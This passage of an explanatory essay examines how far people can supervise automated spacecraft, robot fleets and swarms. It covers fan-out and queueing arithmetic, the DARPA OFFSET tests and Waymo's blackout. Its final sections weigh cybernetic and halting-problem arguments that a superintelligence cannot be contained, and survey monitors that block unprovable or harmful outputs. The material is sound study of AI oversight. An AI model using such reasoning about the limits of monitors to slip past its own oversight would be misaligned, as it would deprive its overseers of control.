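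This work does not obviously exceed human capacity. If a controller spent five minutes on each manoeuvre, six months of manoeuvres would take about 17,300 hours, or full-time work for about seventeen people. The true figure would be higher, since the team would also have to check warnings that turned out not to need a manoeuvre and keep someone on duty at night. But SpaceX could afford a team several times that size. Software does the work more cheaply and never leaves a late warning waiting in a queue.

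SpaceX also listed 22 events in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. In 19 of them, predictions of the other object's position were too poor or came too late. Five of those involved a single badly tracked object with long booms, and five more involved newly launched payloads whose operators had not supplied good enough predictions in time. The remaining three of the 22 happened because a website that distributes collision warnings was temporarily down.

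The software, then, was limited mostly by the data it received. SpaceX complained that some operators publish impossible trajectories for their satellites or give no contact details, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither trajectories nor contact details. To fix this, operators and governments would have to agree to exchange better data; a faster computer would not help. However, SpaceX wrote the only detailed account of these events, and it has its own reasons to blame others.

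Successful manoeuvres also leave some risk. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, puts the remaining chance of a collision at about one in a million per manoeuvre (quoted in Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). Starlink made more than 355,000 manoeuvres in the year to May 2026, and Lewis expects its all-time total to reach a million as early as June 2027. If each manoeuvre leaves a one-in-a-million risk, a million of them carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision.

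That estimate is probably too high for Starlink's present rule, under which a satellite may move when the risk is below one in a million. If the risk remaining after each manoeuvre were a tenth as large, the chance of a collision over a million manoeuvres would be about 10 per cent. But Tommaso Sgobba, director of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that the calculated probabilities are highly inaccurate because nobody can predict the changing drag of the upper atmosphere. He thinks satellites often move to avoid objects that would have missed them anyway.

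The rising number of manoeuvres is also a poor measure of how crowded space has become. De Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that an earlier rise came as SpaceX lowered its risk threshold for manoeuvring, so satellites were moving to avoid smaller risks than before.

The planned fleets are far larger. SpaceX has applied to expand Starlink from about 10,000 satellites to 100,000. On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved another SpaceX plan, for up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*). They would orbit between about 500 and 1,000 kilometres up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX may not manage to launch that many.

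If it did, and each satellite made 40 manoeuvres a year as Starlink satellites now do, the fleet would make more than one every second. Checking them at five minutes each would occupy about 1,600 people full time. Crowding could push the number of manoeuvres much higher. Sgobba notes that doubling the satellites in one band of orbits roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might meet. No company is likely to pay people to approve so many manoeuvres one by one.

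People would still have to decide how many satellites to allow and where. Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all opposed the plan, and the FCC's filing records concerns about collisions and failed disposals. SpaceX promised to test satellites at lower altitudes before raising them. Lewis thinks it is safe to keep different constellations in separate orbits, but that would let the first company to reach an altitude shut the others out. Regulators have to settle that dispute because avoidance software cannot, and if they settle it badly, the software will have to prevent many more collisions.

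### When people took over

The early designers of the Apollo spacecraft wanted to automate almost everything, leaving astronauts only the decision whether to abort in an emergency (Sim, Cummings and Smith, 2008, *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions*). The astronauts fought for more control. Several later flights supported their case, although a serious accident also happened under manual control.

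In March 1966, Gemini 8 began to spin out of control after docking with an uncrewed target vehicle. Neil Armstrong and David Scott suspected the target and undocked, but one of their own thrusters had stuck on, and the spin sped up to about one turn a second. Armstrong shut off the main thrusters and stopped the spin with the re-entry thrusters. Both men survived, but they had to end the mission early.

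Three years later, Apollo 11's computer was steering the lander toward a crater surrounded by boulders. Armstrong took partial control and flew on to smoother ground. He set the lander's tilt and rate of descent, and the computer adjusted the engine to match, so this was closer to flying an F-16 than to working every control by hand.

Docking Boeing's Starliner at the International Space Station in June 2024 took a pilot, ground controllers and software. Several thrusters failed as the spacecraft approached the station with two astronauts aboard. One of them, Barry Wilmore, flew it by hand for part of the approach. The controllers then restored most of the thrusters, and the software completed the docking. NASA later judged the spacecraft too risky for the crew's return trip and brought it back empty. The crew came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

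In June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, commander of the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control in a test of manual docking. He watched a television picture from the ship and had poor information about its distance and speed. The ship came in too fast and hit the station, puncturing one of its modules. The crew had to cut cables to seal off the module.

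Tsibliyev's problem was a lack of good measurements rather than distance, since the cargo ship was close by and the radio delay was negligible. In the other three cases, the pilots were aboard the spacecraft they were flying and could see or feel its movements directly. Four famous flights cannot show whether people or machines are safer overall, because thousands of uneventful manoeuvres by both attract no attention. They do show that whether a person rescues a failing spacecraft or wrecks a healthy one can depend on having enough time and information to act.

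One reason for human takeovers has also become weaker. Sim and colleagues reported that some engineers wanted pilots to control the end of a lunar landing because people might be better at finding safe, level ground. Thirteen years later, Perseverance's landing computer found safe ground on Mars by itself. The landing showed that this job doesn't always need a person, though it didn't prove that the computer could match a pilot everywhere.

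The Space Shuttle shows how hard it can be to decide whether people or machines should fly. It had an automatic landing system, but NASA never tested it in flight because it thought the risk was too high with so few shuttles. Pilots also believed that using the system would weaken their control and their awareness of what the vehicle was doing. They made about 600 practice landings in a training aircraft before their first flight, partly to prepare for emergencies in which the automation might not work.

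Yet even a manual landing passed through a computer, which filtered the pilot's commands. During a test flight in 1977, a pilot's corrections made the shuttle swing instead of steadying it, and engineers increased the filtering to prevent this. Sim and colleagues judged the debate over automatic landing to be largely qualitative, and people kept landing the shuttle although no one had shown that they did it better than the automatic system.

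### The work of a rover team

People have been most clearly useful when something unexpected went wrong and they had time to think about it. Sim and colleagues counted seven failures on the rovers Spirit and Opportunity that would have ended or badly limited the mission without human help. Soon after Spirit rolled onto Martian soil, it stopped communicating for three days and then restarted itself hundreds of times a day. Engineers traced the problem to the way it stored data and ran it without the faulty memory until they could repair the software.

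Months later, one of Spirit's wheels began to draw too much current. Engineers mixed artificial Martian sand in a laboratory, experimented with a test rover, and found that Spirit could still move by driving in reverse. They also changed Opportunity's landing software at the last minute after studying Spirit's descent, and the change may have saved Opportunity from a crash.

None of these repairs required quick reactions. The rovers could wait while people experimented, so the distance to Mars did little harm. The seven rescues suggest that a mission benefits from having people who can change the software, since no designer foresees every fault. They don't prove that software could never make such repairs itself, because they date from the 2000s and Stahl cites later research on software that identifies faults and adapts to them in real time.

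Janet Vertesi, a Princeton University sociologist who has studied NASA's spacecraft teams at work, argues that the rovers extend what people can do rather than replace them. In *The robot that NASA sent to Mars shows the solution*, Vertesi (2023) gives the example of the rovers' cameras. A person standing on Mars would see a dim, reddish landscape, so engineers fitted the cameras with filters that pick up infrared light. The rover sends back the pictures, and scientists argue over what they mean. She says the onboard AI can find a driveable path or suggest a picture to take, but cannot produce a scientific finding.

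Vertesi also found that the teams cared about their machines. She saw engineers cry when dust storms threatened Spirit and Opportunity. She attributes this care to daily work with the rovers and shared responsibility for them, and thinks it brings out people's human qualities.

Her evidence comes from unusual workplaces, however. A Mars mission has one or two very expensive robots and a large group of experts who want to understand another planet. A company with thousands of cheap satellites has less reason to give each one that much attention. Vertesi also wrote before some of the team's planning moved to software, through the onboard planner and the drives that Claude planned. The scientists still choose the questions, but people now do less of the work of turning those questions into rover movements.

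Distant missions may also leave people with less data to judge. One instrument on a Europa lander could collect 40 times as much data in a minute as the lander could send home in its lifetime, according to Stahl. Upcoming missions will therefore use AI to summarise their measurements and select what to send. This limits human control in a way that slow steering does not, because scientists can send a rover back to a rock they saw in a picture but are unlikely to ask about one the software left out. They can set the selection rules and request random samples of the rejected data, but each sample uses some of the limited bandwidth.

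### Is AI ready to run spacecraft?

In August 2026, two writers took different views of how much further this should go. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, argued that growing constellations are becoming harder for human operators to manage, and asked whether the industry would let AI help. He was chief technology officer of the satellite company SES from 2011 to 2019 and later advised its chief executive, according to his Space.com profile, *Martin Halliwell*. He knows the operators' problems firsthand, but comes from an industry that would save money if AI solved them. The article's summary, that AI "will soon be able to help", is more cautious than its title.

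A week later, Brown (2026) took a narrower view in *AI will not pilot future spacecraft like a human captain*, on the news site Space Daily. He expects AI to choose routes, spot hazards and keep missions working when signals from Earth take minutes or hours to arrive, but not to command the missions. The two disagree less than their titles suggest, because Halliwell writes about large numbers of satellites near Earth and Brown about distant missions, and both want software to do more of the work.

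Stahl gives a better reason for caution than either title does. The workings of AI systems are often hard to inspect, and engineers cannot test a spacecraft in every situation it may meet, so they will have to rely almost entirely on simulation. Simulation can miss faults like the one that locked up Remote Agent's software. Stahl nevertheless thinks the biggest obstacle may be the space agencies, which tend to see AI as an added risk and overlook its potential to make missions more reliable. He works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration.

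"AI" also covers systems that need very different amounts of trust. Starlink's satellites apply a numerical threshold that people chose, and have done so hundreds of thousands of times. That is good evidence for automatic collision avoidance, but little evidence about whether a language model could safely run a mission. There is much less evidence for language models. Claude planned two drives on Mars, and engineers checked its work both times before the rover moved.

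## How many robots can one person supervise?

Robots that balance and steer themselves still sometimes need people. A warehouse robot may jam against a fallen box, or a van may be parked on a delivery drone's landing spot, and somebody has to work out what to do. One person can supervise many robots if the robots rarely need help and each problem is quick to solve.

### Dividing up the operator's time

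Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can keep usefully at work. Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023). Fan-out depends on how long a robot works acceptably without attention (neglect time) and how long the operator must attend to a robot before leaving it alone again (interaction time).

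Suppose a robot can work alone for 600 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. After helping one robot, the operator has 600 seconds before it needs attention again. That is enough time to help twenty others, so the operator can look after 21 robots in all:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 600/30 + 1 = 21

For one operator to supervise a thousand robots at 30 seconds each, every robot would have to work alone for 999 × 30 seconds, or about 8.3 hours. If the robots still needed help every ten minutes, the operator would have to solve each problem in 0.6 seconds, barely enough time to read an error message. Better displays and more practice can shorten the interaction time, but a person will still need time to see the problem and decide what to do. Neglect time, the time a robot can work alone, can be lengthened without any such limit, so large fleets depend mainly on robots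 that seldom need help.

Interaction time also includes finding out what has gone wrong. If the operator spends 15 seconds working out where the robot is and what it was doing, and then 30 seconds helping it, the fan-out drops from 21 to 14.

### Waiting for help

The formula assumes perfect timing. With 21 robots, the visits take up all 630 seconds of each round, and every robot must need help at the exact moment the operator finishes with the one before. Real robots need help at irregular times. Sometimes two need it together and one has to wait, and sometimes none needs it and the operator sits idle. Because the schedule has no slack, the operator can never make up the idle time.

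Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the delay. In the simplest queue, calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, and one person answers them in order. The length of each call also varies at random. If the person is busy for a fraction ρ (rho) of the time, the average wait before help begins is:

average wait = interaction time × ρ/(1 − ρ)

| Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait, with 30-second calls |
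|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 99% | about 50 minutes |

At 100 per cent, the queue grows without limit. A real fleet does somewhat better, because a robot that is already waiting does not call again. Fifteen of the robots in the example would keep the operator busy about 70 per cent of the time, and the average wait would be closer to 40 seconds than 70.

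When one operator supervises all 21 robots, on average only about 17 are working and the rest are stopped. A 22nd robot would add only about half a robot's worth of work, because the operator has so little time left for it.

The effect of a delay depends on what the robot does while it waits for an operator. A shelf-carrying robot that stops safely in an aisle loses a minute's work. A drone uses up its battery while it hovers, and may have to land before help comes. An operator can only keep robots in a queue if they can stay safe without help until their turn.

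### When the lights go out

These calculations also assume that the robots get into trouble independently. If a hundred robots each need 30 seconds of help at the same moment, one operator takes 50 minutes to help them all, and the average robot waits about 25 minutes. Ten operators could do it in five minutes, but on an ordinary day most of them would have little to do.

Something like this happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car would send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go on. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars stood in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

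Some made-up figures show how quickly a remote worker can be overloaded. Suppose each car normally needs one 30-second answer an hour. A worker who is busy 70 per cent of the time can look after 84 cars. If traffic lights fail and every car needs help once every five minutes, the 84 cars send about a thousand requests an hour, but the worker can answer at most 120. A company's ratio of staff to vehicles is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the vehicles need help on a bad day.

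Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The software would then make more of the decisions, and the cars would send fewer requests to the queue. This supports the five-step argument's forecast that people will hand tasks over. Any remote worker could have judged whether a given junction was clear, but there were too few workers to judge them all in time.

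Robots that run the same software can also fail together without an outside cause. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, point out that engineers who design digital controls for nuclear plants worry most about faults that every identical copy shares. The established defence is to use several different designs. A fleet owner could do the same, but operators would have to learn how each design behaves, which would probably lengthen the interaction time.

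### One at a time, or all together

When an operator helps independent robots one by one, the effort rises in proportion to their number. Olsen and Wood tested this kind of supervision in an early study where users gave goals to simulated robots searching an area. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood expected the figure to depend heavily on the task, so eight isn't a general human limit.

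Robots that must cooperate take more effort to supervise. Taranta and colleagues give the example of two vehicles pushing a box by its corners. If one gets ahead, the box turns, so the operator has to keep switching between them to straighten it. Ten robots can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950. Few tasks require the operator to coordinate every pair, but the effort can still rise much faster than the number of robots.

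Giving one command to the whole group avoids this problem. Becker and colleagues tested this with an online game in which players used the arrow keys to push every robot in the same direction at once. The robots had no intelligence. Players used between 1 and 500 robots to push a large hexagon through an S-shaped maze, and the total force stayed the same regardless of how many robots they used.

Players finished fastest with about 130 robots. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports the continued experiments, in which more than 5,000 people completed over 20,000 trials. The best times were again near 130 robots, but the times rose only gradually between 50 robots and 500. For this task, then, a player could direct 500 robots almost as easily as 50.

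Players also finished faster in a version of the game that showed only the group's average position than in one that showed all hundred robots. Test players found a hundred moving dots overwhelming, whereas steering by a summary that also marked the group's spread felt like using a slightly spongy tool. The games recorded only successful attempts by people who had chosen to play, so the average person may be slower, but this does not obviously explain why the simpler display helped.

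However, Shahrokhi and colleagues proved that a shared command cannot steer the robots independently. If every robot receives the same push, the difference in speed between any two robots never changes. The player can control only the group's average position and speed in each direction, no matter how many robots there are. Obstacles can overcome this limit, since a wall may stop one robot while another moves on.

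The limit was noticeable when players had to put individual robots in particular places, which took longer as the number of robots rose from one to ten. An operator who moves a thousand robots with one command has much less control than one who can place each robot, although this may not matter for pushing a box.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

Most useful fleets need a form of control between ordering each robot separately and giving every robot the same command. The largest field tests of such control took place in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, which paid teams to develop swarms of small robots for use in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

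A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed drones and wheeled robots around a mock town. The robots searched for printed tags that represented bombs, enemies, civilians and information. Some tags could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it.

The commander could order the swarm to inspect a building, and software chose suitable robots nearby. Each robot then planned its own route. The team had prepared the mission plan beforehand and tested it in simulation, so the commander could issue many orders at once. Julie Adams, who led the study, told Oregon State University that a single person cannot drive that many vehicles. She compared the commander to a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and makes small changes to it.

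The researchers measured workload by recording the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. An algorithm turned these into a score out of 100 every five seconds, and 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 were that high, or about 3 per cent. From this, IEEE Spectrum reported that the commanders were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time.

The overloads were not evenly spread, though, and occurred in eight of the twelve shifts the researchers measured. On 16 November, the team sent out as many robots as it could for distinguished visitors, and 16 per cent of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The commander had to free robots that were blocking one another and send out replacements for those the tags had disabled.

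The longest unbroken overload, later that morning, lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. It came from checking the state of the swarm rather than steering it, as the commander tried to work out how many robots were still active, how many were disabled and how many drones needed new batteries. By the earlier arithmetic, an operator who is busy for that long falls behind by about seven 30-second calls.

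The result supports the claim that one person can direct about a hundred robots, but only with several qualifications. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. On the main test days, the swarm combined 81 to 93 real robots with 30 to 125 simulated ones. On a later shift with 140 real robots, the two commanders directed the swarm together.

One person gave the swarm its orders, but other people on the ground did much of the work needed to run it. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so a crew changed them during the mission. Safety spotters watched the robots, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived disabled drones.

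The 3 per cent figure is also rather uncertain, and could be too high or too low. The researchers couldn't fit an eye tracker under the headset, so for visual effort they used an average from a model of a different task. Their noise meter malfunctioned on every shift. Stress also seems to have raised the commanders' heart rates and made their physical effort look greater than it was.

A simultaneous failure also happened here on 17 November, when the radio network linking the robots had problems for about an hour and a half. After every network restart, the team had to restart all the robots and the software that assigned their tasks. Almost nothing was flying during this time, so no one could have supervised the swarm.

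The other team in the final exercise, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman, used more machines. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They wanted a soldier who now controls one machine to be able to control 150 or more. Like Adams's team, they were describing a system they had built themselves. In both cases the exercise lasted days, whereas a company would have to run a fleet for months or years.

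### Noticing that one is missing

The commander's trouble counting active robots raises the question of how well people keep track of a swarm whose size changes. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) ran two online studies with 34 people in all, described in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. Each participant watched a series of seven-second clips showing 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. During each clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

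Workload ratings depended partly on the previous clip. After a small reduction in the number of drones, people tended to report a higher workload than if the number had been at its new level all along, and after a small increase they tended to report a lower one. The pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, perhaps because a large change made people start afresh. Increases of eight drones also made people less accurate.

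These effects were modest, and a real control system would normally raise an alarm if a drone vanished. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that operators spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems than watching. But the study suggests that if one operator goes off duty and hands twelve robots to another, the second operator's load depends on more than the new total. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one maximum swarm size, since the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour all affect the limit.

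### Software that chooses who gets help

If operators struggle to notice which robot needs them, software can look for it instead. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained a program to imitate an operator's own choices. Each participant first looked after four simulated robots that were trying to cross three rooms in a video game without being hurt. The participant could take over any robot while the others carried on by themselves. From these choices the program learned to give each robot a score for how much it needed the operator. It assumed that the operator would choose robot i with probability:

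P(i) = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all the robots)

According to this rule, a robot that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The rule compares the robots with one another, so it allows for the possibility that an operator ignored one robot because another was in worse trouble. In tests with simulated operators, the program's choices matched the operator's true preference 79 per cent of the time. A simpler program that treated every ignored robot as not needing help matched it only 32 per cent of the time.

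The twelve participants then looked after twelve robots. They did significantly better when the program switched them to the robot it predicted they would choose than when they chose for themselves. They also found the work easier, rating it 4.5 out of 7 with the program and 2.9 without it. In an earlier trial, the program only highlighted a robot and left the choice to the user, but people found this confusing and preferred the automatic switching.

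With this method, the operator still drives the robots but no longer decides where to look. If the program gives a low score to a robot in an unfamiliar kind of trouble, the operator may not see it in time. The program learned from people managing four robots in a game, and the only test on real machines used up to three small robots, with one of the researchers as the operator.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considered several supervisors sharing a larger fleet. Its best method sent help first to robots that were stuck, then to robots whose software had low confidence in its choice of action, and then to robots likely to get stuck soon. Every correction also trained all the robots. If this works, each correction lengthens the whole fleet's neglect time, so one person can gradually look after more robots.

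In a simulation with a hundred robots and ten supervisors, the fleet using this method completed up to 8.8 times as many tasks per unit of supervisor time as fleets using the methods it was compared with. But the supervisors were also simulated. They were modeled as always knowing the state of every robot and switching between robots without delay, both of which people find hard.

In a test with two people and four real robot arms pushing a small cube around a board, the advantage was only slight. One reason may be that there are often several equally good ways to push a cube, and people choose among them arbitrarily. The software then cannot determine which one to copy and requests help it doesn't need. Better allocation of human attention looks useful, but we shouldn't expect the gains from the simulation to carry over to a real control room.

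Hoque and colleagues mention that Amazon, Waymo and Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, already use remote operators to help their robots. These companies rely on the robots to signal when they need help, so operators don't have to watch machines that are working well. But a robot that doesn't detect its own mistake won't signal for help.

### Launching a thousand machines

Small crews reportedly direct much larger numbers in drone light shows, where thousands of drones may form pictures in the sky. Designers plan every drone's path beforehand, and the drones follow their paths using satellite positioning and a shared clock. The person in charge starts the show, watches the weather and the airspace, and can call it off. If one drone fails, it lands or falls out of the picture, and nobody tries to return it to the show.

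Fan-out has little meaning for such a show because no drone needs help during its ten-minute flight. A drone's neglect time is longer than the flight, so one person could launch ten thousand drones as easily as a hundred. The show demonstrates good planning and reliable machines in empty sky, but not that one person could supervise ten thousand delivery drones, which would encounter unplanned obstacles such as people, dogs and washing lines.

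Figures for military and research swarms need the same care. Taranta and colleagues recount that an earlier American project flew fifty drones at once with two people in charge. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company that makes GURU, say their software coordinates teams of 200 aircraft while a person can override it, but the aircraft are simulated. The Northrop Grumman team's 174 vehicles are more impressive than either, because they were real and had to react to what they found.

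Companies have good reason to want one person to supervise many robots in everyday work. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that delivery drones make business sense on a large scale, which will require one person to be responsible for many of them.

How many robots one person can supervise depends on how often they break down. If each robot in the warehouse with a thousand robots breaks down once a day and takes a person five minutes to fix, the repairs take about 83 hours of work a day. To keep each person busy 70 per cent of the time, the warehouse needs five people on duty at all times, or one for every 200 robots. For one person to manage the whole fleet with the same workload, each robot would have to run for about five days between breakdowns.

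## Does complexity make human control impossible in principle?

Some theorists argue that a sufficiently complex machine is beyond human control no matter how many people look after it. If so, adding staff would not solve the problem, as it can when a warehouse has more breakdowns than its mechanics can handle. These theorists draw on cybernetics, which deals with how many different responses a controller needs, and on computability theory, which deals with what one program can find out about another.

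### Enough different responses

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit that applies to every regulator, meaning anything that tries to hold a system steady against disturbances. He called the number of different states a thing can be in its variety. His law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must cancel. *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013) gives the law as a subtraction, which works if everything is in bits:

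uncertainty left in the outcome ≥ uncertainty of the disturbances − variety of the regulator

If there are eight equally likely disturbances (three bits) and the regulator has two responses (one bit), at least two bits of uncertainty remain, so at least four outcomes are still possible. A regulator that always does the same thing removes no uncertainty. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, linked the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. The data-rate theorem is related to both and applies to errors that grow.

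The result depends heavily on how one counts the disturbances. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) explains that two states should count as one if the same response works for both.

Suppose each of the warehouse's thousand robots is in one of four states: no fault, a flat battery, a jammed wheel or a lost position. Two bits distinguish four states, so the fleet's condition can vary by up to 2,000 bits. The operator can carry on, slow every robot down, call in more mechanics or close the warehouse, and these four choices amount to two bits. If every combination of faults needed its own response, at least 1,998 bits of variation would remain uncontrolled. Even an operator who could instruct each robot separately would need 200 seconds to specify 2,000 bits, at the ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimated.

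Two thousand bits is the worst case, in which all four states are equally likely. If each robot is free of faults 99 per cent of the time and the three faults are equally common, the figure falls to about 97 bits, which is still far more than two bits.

Now suppose each robot's own software stops it safely if anything is wrong. The three faults need the same response, so they count as one state, and the software chooses between running and stopping. Together the robots supply up to 1,000 bits of response, none of which comes from the operator. The operator sees only how many robots have stopped, which is one of 1,001 possible numbers, or just under ten bits. Picking one of the four fleet-level choices takes only two bits.

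The mechanics still have to find out which fault each robot has, but that can wait as long as each robot detects its own fault and stops safely. But the operator's summary can leave out something important, such as where the robots stopped. If it shows only that fifty robots have stopped, the operator can't tell whether they are scattered around the warehouse and can wait for a mechanic, or are all in front of the fire exit, where somebody has to move them at once.

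Ashby's law therefore proves that one person cannot supply a different response to every fault in a large fleet, but that doesn't mean the person has lost control. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) separates the controller, who decides on the desired outcome, from the regulator, which has to achieve it despite disturbances. In the warehouse, the operator who decides that no faulty robot may keep moving is the controller, and the robots' software is the regulator. The third step of the five-step argument treats these two roles as one.

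*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, in which a controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. A thermostat can control the temperature of a room even though it is much simpler than the air in it, because most rearrangements of the air molecules make no difference to the temperature. So the stronger version cannot hold for every kind of complexity.

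*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) similarly argues that a regulator with a large-scale response can use a coarse description of its surroundings to counteract large-scale changes. If a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights, one instruction might be enough for a whole fleet of driverless taxis, because they all face the same problem. One instruction would not be enough for a thousand small problems that each need a person's judgement.

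### Must a controller understand what it controls?

To sort faults into a few groups, an operator must know which differences matter, and that takes some understanding of the machines. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses the theorem to argue that people cannot control a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, because successful control requires a model and people cannot model such a system.

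The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. It covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. A regulator that picks at random between two equally good responses may do just as well without being a model in the theorem's sense. Being a model in that sense also takes less than the word suggests. The regulator only has to give one response to each state of the system, so even the rule that stops a robot for any of three faults would qualify.

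The original proof also assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system and that its responses have fixed results. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in the real world.

Virgo and colleagues proved a different version, for machines that sense only part of their surroundings. They call a regulator good if it can keep itself and its surroundings within acceptable limits indefinitely, given a suitable start. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees is an example. An outside observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates when its sensors pick up something new. But these beliefs may be trivial, perhaps no more than "everything is still within limits".

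A good controller therefore needs to distinguish situations that call for different actions, but doesn't need to know about other differences. A taxi passenger may not know how a gearbox works but can tell when the taxi is going the wrong way. An operator needs to know little more than the colour of a robot's light if robots showing green always behave acceptably. If a robot can show green while doing something harmful, the operator has to know much more about how it works.

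### Adding levels

Even a weak regulator can be useful if others deal with most of the disturbances first. *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979) extended Ashby's theory to social systems with several levels of control. Under the law, as Joslyn (1993) states it in *Law of Requisite Hierarchy*, weaker and more uncertain regulators need more hierarchy to achieve the same result. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* explains why: each control loop removes some of the variation, and a loop above it can remove some of what is left.

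Suppose a fleet has a thousand problems an hour. If the robots' own rules solve 90 per cent of them, and the software that coordinates the fleet solves 90 per cent of the remainder, only ten reach the operator, who can spend up to six minutes on each.

However, Aulin wrote that hierarchy compensates for weak regulators only "to a certain extent", and Principia Cybernetica Web notes that adding levels also has a negative effect. For example, a level may fail to pass on a warning. If each level passes on 98 per cent of the warnings the next one should see, three levels lose about 6 per cent of them and ten lose about 18 per cent.

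Aulin's law describes a tendency and doesn't specify how many levels a fleet needs. Aulin was thinking of societies, and according to *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy*, he expected them to need less hierarchy as production per person rose. His law helps explain how a slow human operator can direct a thousand fast robots. But it doesn't require the top level to be human, so it can't show that people will stay there.

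### Programs that no checker can judge

If operators cannot foresee everything a machine might do, they could use software to check its program before running it. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no such check can work for a superintelligence. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever.

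Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve this problem in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
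2. Take any program and write a new one that first runs it in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if the original program finishes.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether the original finishes.
5. No program can reveal that in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it concerns all possible programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine must be able to run any program. They also define containment strictly, as a control that blocks the machine when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. People can challenge both the assumption and the definition.

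*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), challenges the assumption by pointing out that engineers deal with particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER accepts that complex programs may be hard to predict in practice and have unintended consequences.

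Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those used for train scheduling, but argue that a machine with such restrictions could not help with problems like epidemics and climate change. This claim about usefulness may be true, but the halting problem doesn't prove it. It is also implausible that restricted programs would be inadequate for robots that only have to carry shelves.

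A different objection to the strict definition is that the proof rules out only a checker that correctly classifies every program as harmful or harmless. A monitor could instead block every program it can't prove harmless. It would block many harmless programs, but it would never let a harmful one through as long as its proofs were correct and its definition of harm was complete.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking each output of an AI model instead of the whole program. A filter replaces any output it rejects with a safe default, which for a warehouse robot could be an order to stop. This works even if nobody can verify the model, provided the model always finishes its calculation. Somebody must still define precisely which outputs are harmful, and Melo and colleagues regard that as the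 main difficulty.

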